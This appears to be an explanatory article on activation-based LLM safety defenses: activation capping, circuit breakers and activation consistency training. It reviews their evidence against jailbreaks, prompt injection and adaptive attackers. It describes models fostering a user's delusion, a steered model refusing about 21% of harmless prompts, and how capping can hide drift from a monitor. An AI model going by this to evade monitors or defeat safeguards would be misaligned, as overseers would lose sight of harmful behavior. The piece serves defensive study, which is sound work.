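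The evidence that capping helps in these conversations is a few case studies. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were awakening its consciousness, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama failed to recognize that a distressed user was in danger. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with capping, Qwen gave more measured answers, and Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. But they replayed the user's original messages, so the results don't show how a conversation would have developed once the model's answers changed. The results also don't show how often models give harmful answers across ordinary conversations with and without the cap, and the 60% figure doesn't either, because it comes from the jailbreak prompts.

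A related experiment shows that restoring the projection need not restore the behavior. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted long coding sessions to ask models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after a long session it might name Python. The scores for how assistant-like the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 3, dropped by at least 0.30 points for 17 of 23 models.

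Ding and colleagues then pushed Qwen 3 32B back along Lu and colleagues' axis. The projection recovered as they pushed harder, but the score for the answers fell by 0.24 instead of rising. This shows that the projection can return to normal while the behavior it is supposed to track does not. It doesn't refute the results on harmful answers, because Ding and colleagues added a fixed push at one layer rather than capping eight, and the behavior they tested, having a favorite programming language, is harmless. A short scripted exchange that reminded models of their role worked much better, restoring the usual manner in nearly all the models they tried it on.

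The threshold may also need to change with the setting. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a steering strength tuned in single-turn chat can be badly wrong when the model acts as an agent. Lu and colleagues also set τ using answers to single questions.

Capping has passed only a fixed test of its resistance to attackers. Lu and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat it, and nobody appears to have published a systematic one since. Such an attack would look for harmful answers that occur while the projection stays above τ. The loose correlation between projection and harm gives no reason to think these answers are rare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that adaptive testing overturned the reported robustness of twelve other language-model defenses, including circuit breakers.

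### Training activations toward a target

Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, change the model's weights instead of correcting activations while it runs. Developers collect harmful examples and fine-tune the model until its activations on them are at right angles to the original ones. Two lists of numbers are at right angles if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, as with (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Developers hope that later layers, which learned to turn the original activations into a harmful answer, can't do so with the new ones.

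Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, contrast activation consistency training (ACT) with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers move the activations for harmful inputs somewhere new, while ACT makes the activations for a disguised request resemble those for its plain version. If the model already refuses the plain version, it should then refuse the disguised one too.

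Each training example pairs a plain prompt with an altered one. The two usually have only about six tokens in common, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. ACT minimizes

Σ ‖h_new(altered prompt) − h_old(plain prompt)‖²

over those tokens and every layer, where "old" is a frozen copy of the original model. If a layer had two activations, (1, 2) on the plain prompt and (3, 1) on the altered one, it would contribute 2² + 1² = 5 to the loss. A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts, so that the model's behavior on them changes as little as possible.

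With both methods, even the constraint on activations is only a training goal. Capping enforces its floor on every input, but ACT can leave a large difference between activations on a prompt unlike those it was trained on. The link from activations to output is tighter for ACT, though. If the activations matched exactly and the output layer hadn't changed, the model would give the first token of its answer the same probabilities as the original model did on the plain prompt. Later tokens can also depend on the altered text, so even an exact match wouldn't determine the whole answer.

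Shah and colleagues tested ACT on five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They compared it with output training, which teaches a model to reproduce its original reasoning and answer to the plain prompt. They trained an attacker from scratch against each defended model. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the attacker's 40 attempts succeeded, and the effect of ACT on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

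| Model | Undefended | Output training | ACT | MMLU before and after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15.3% | 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

This is much stronger evidence of resistance to an opponent than the capping study provides, because each attacker could learn from the defense it faced. ACT lowers MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. The attackers were small models that made about 1,800 attempts during training, so a better-funded opponent might do more damage. Shah and colleagues note that neither defense is completely secure and that they did not test attackers with direct access to the model's gradients.

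ACT seems to take effect before the model starts to reason. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that favored compliance, ACT models still refused at least 98% of harmful requests, while most models with output training often complied. In Qwen3-8B, much of what ACT had learned amounted to a shift along one direction at each layer. Adding that shift to the undefended model made it refuse jailbreaks. At moderate strengths, the model refused almost no harmless prompts, but at the highest strength tested, it refused about 21% of them.

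The same method was much weaker against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model is asked to process. On one standard set of fixed attacks, ACT cut the success rate to 0.7% for Qwen3-8B and 2.0% for Gemma. When an attacker trained against the defense had eight tries at each task, it succeeded on 59.3% of the tasks with Qwen3-8B and at least 96% with Gemma. The extra tries can't explain the difference, because eight independent tries with a 2% chance each would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time.

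ACT still beat output training against these attackers on four of the five models. Shah and colleagues suggest combining the two, with ACT shaping the activations before the model reasons and output training guiding what follows. They haven't tested whether the protections would add up or interfere with each other.

### Partial protection without a guarantee

A defense can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1,000 of a million ordinary conversations. If capping activations reduced that by 60%, 600 fewer conversations would contain harmful answers, and that would justify capping without a formal proof. The reduction would have to hold in ordinary conversations, and a developer could measure whether it does.

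The case is weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. If a defense lowers the chance of success from 75% to 30% per attempt, it stops most people who try once, but someone who makes ten independent attempts still succeeds about 97% of the time. A defense that makes attacks slower or more expensive may still deter people with little skill or patience. Nasr and colleagues tested whether defenses work against attackers with plenty of computing power, not how hard each defense is to break, so a defense that failed their test may still have made attacks harder.

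The main objection to partial protection is that people may mistake it for a guarantee and take more risks. If a cap cuts the rate of harmful answers by 60%, the total number of harmful answers still rises once developers expose the model to more than two and a half times as many risky conversations, for example by offering it to people in crisis or removing another safeguard. Capping invites this mistake because a developer can truthfully say that the activations never leave the permitted range, and a customer may take this to mean that the model's behavior is guaranteed too.

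Capping can also hide drift from a monitor. Lu and colleagues suggest tracking the projection during use to see when a model is drifting. At a capped layer, the projection after the update is never below τ, so a monitor that reads it there will show a normal value even while the model is giving harmful answers. Developers who want to cap activations and still detect drift can record the projection before the first capped layer.
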